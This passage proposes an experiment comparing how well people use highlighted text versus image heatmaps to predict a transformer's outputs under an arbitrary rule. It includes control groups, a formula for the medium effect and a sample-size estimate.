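Researchers could start with computer-generated scenes, such as a red cup and a green lamp on a table, and produce both a picture of each scene and a written description that names every object, its colour and its position. The image group and the text group would then have the same facts. Ordinary photographs and captions would not work as well, because a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and this alone would make the text easier to interpret.

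The researchers would train one transformer on both the image and text versions to follow a hidden rule, such as "class A if the cup is red". They would check that it follows the rule by changing the cup's colour in both the picture and the description. The rule should be arbitrary, so that people can't predict the output using common sense alone.

Participants would study some scenes with the model's outputs and then predict its outputs for new scenes. The explanations would appear only during the study phase, as in the experiment by Colin and colleagues, and participants would have to predict every item, as *Evaluating Explainable AI* recommends. Each participant would see only one medium, because anyone who worked out the rule from the text could use it with the pictures.

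In a study comparing images with text, one group in each medium would see no highlights, another would see highlights on the feature the model used, and a third would see random highlights. The researchers would adjust the tasks in a pilot until people without highlights did equally well in both media. They would also give everyone enough time to read the whole description, and report response times separately from accuracy.

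The effect of the medium is then the difference between two gains:

$$D=(T_{\text{real}}-T_{\text{random}})-(P_{\text{real}}-P_{\text{random}})$$

Here $T$ is the average accuracy with text and $P$ the average accuracy with pictures. If real highlights raise accuracy from 60% to 76% with text and from 60% to 69% with pictures, $D$ is 7 percentage points. Such a difference is hard to detect. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, researchers would need about 144 people in each of the formula's four groups for an 80% chance of detecting it. Several of the experiments on visual question answering had 10 to 15 people per group.

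The researchers should first place the real highlights themselves, exactly on the feature in the hidden rule. Both displays would then be equally faithful, so $D$ would measure only how well people interpret them. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with the transformer's attention weights. If text had a larger advantage this time, the weights were probably either more faithful for words than for patches, or easier to read for words once converted into shading.

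Comparing rules would also test why text has an advantage, if it has one. When the rule depends on whether a cup is present, a highlighted cup and the highlighted word "cup" give people nearly the same information. When it depends on the cup's colour, the word "red" can be highlighted alone, but a heatmap has to highlight the cup, which also has a shape and a size. If heatmaps are weaker because they show which region the model used but not which feature of that region, text should have a much larger advantage with the colour rule.

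A study could show another group the heatmap with the word "red" printed beside the highlighted cup. If this group did as well as the text group, the advantage of text would come from naming the property, and developers could give image maps the same advantage by adding labels.
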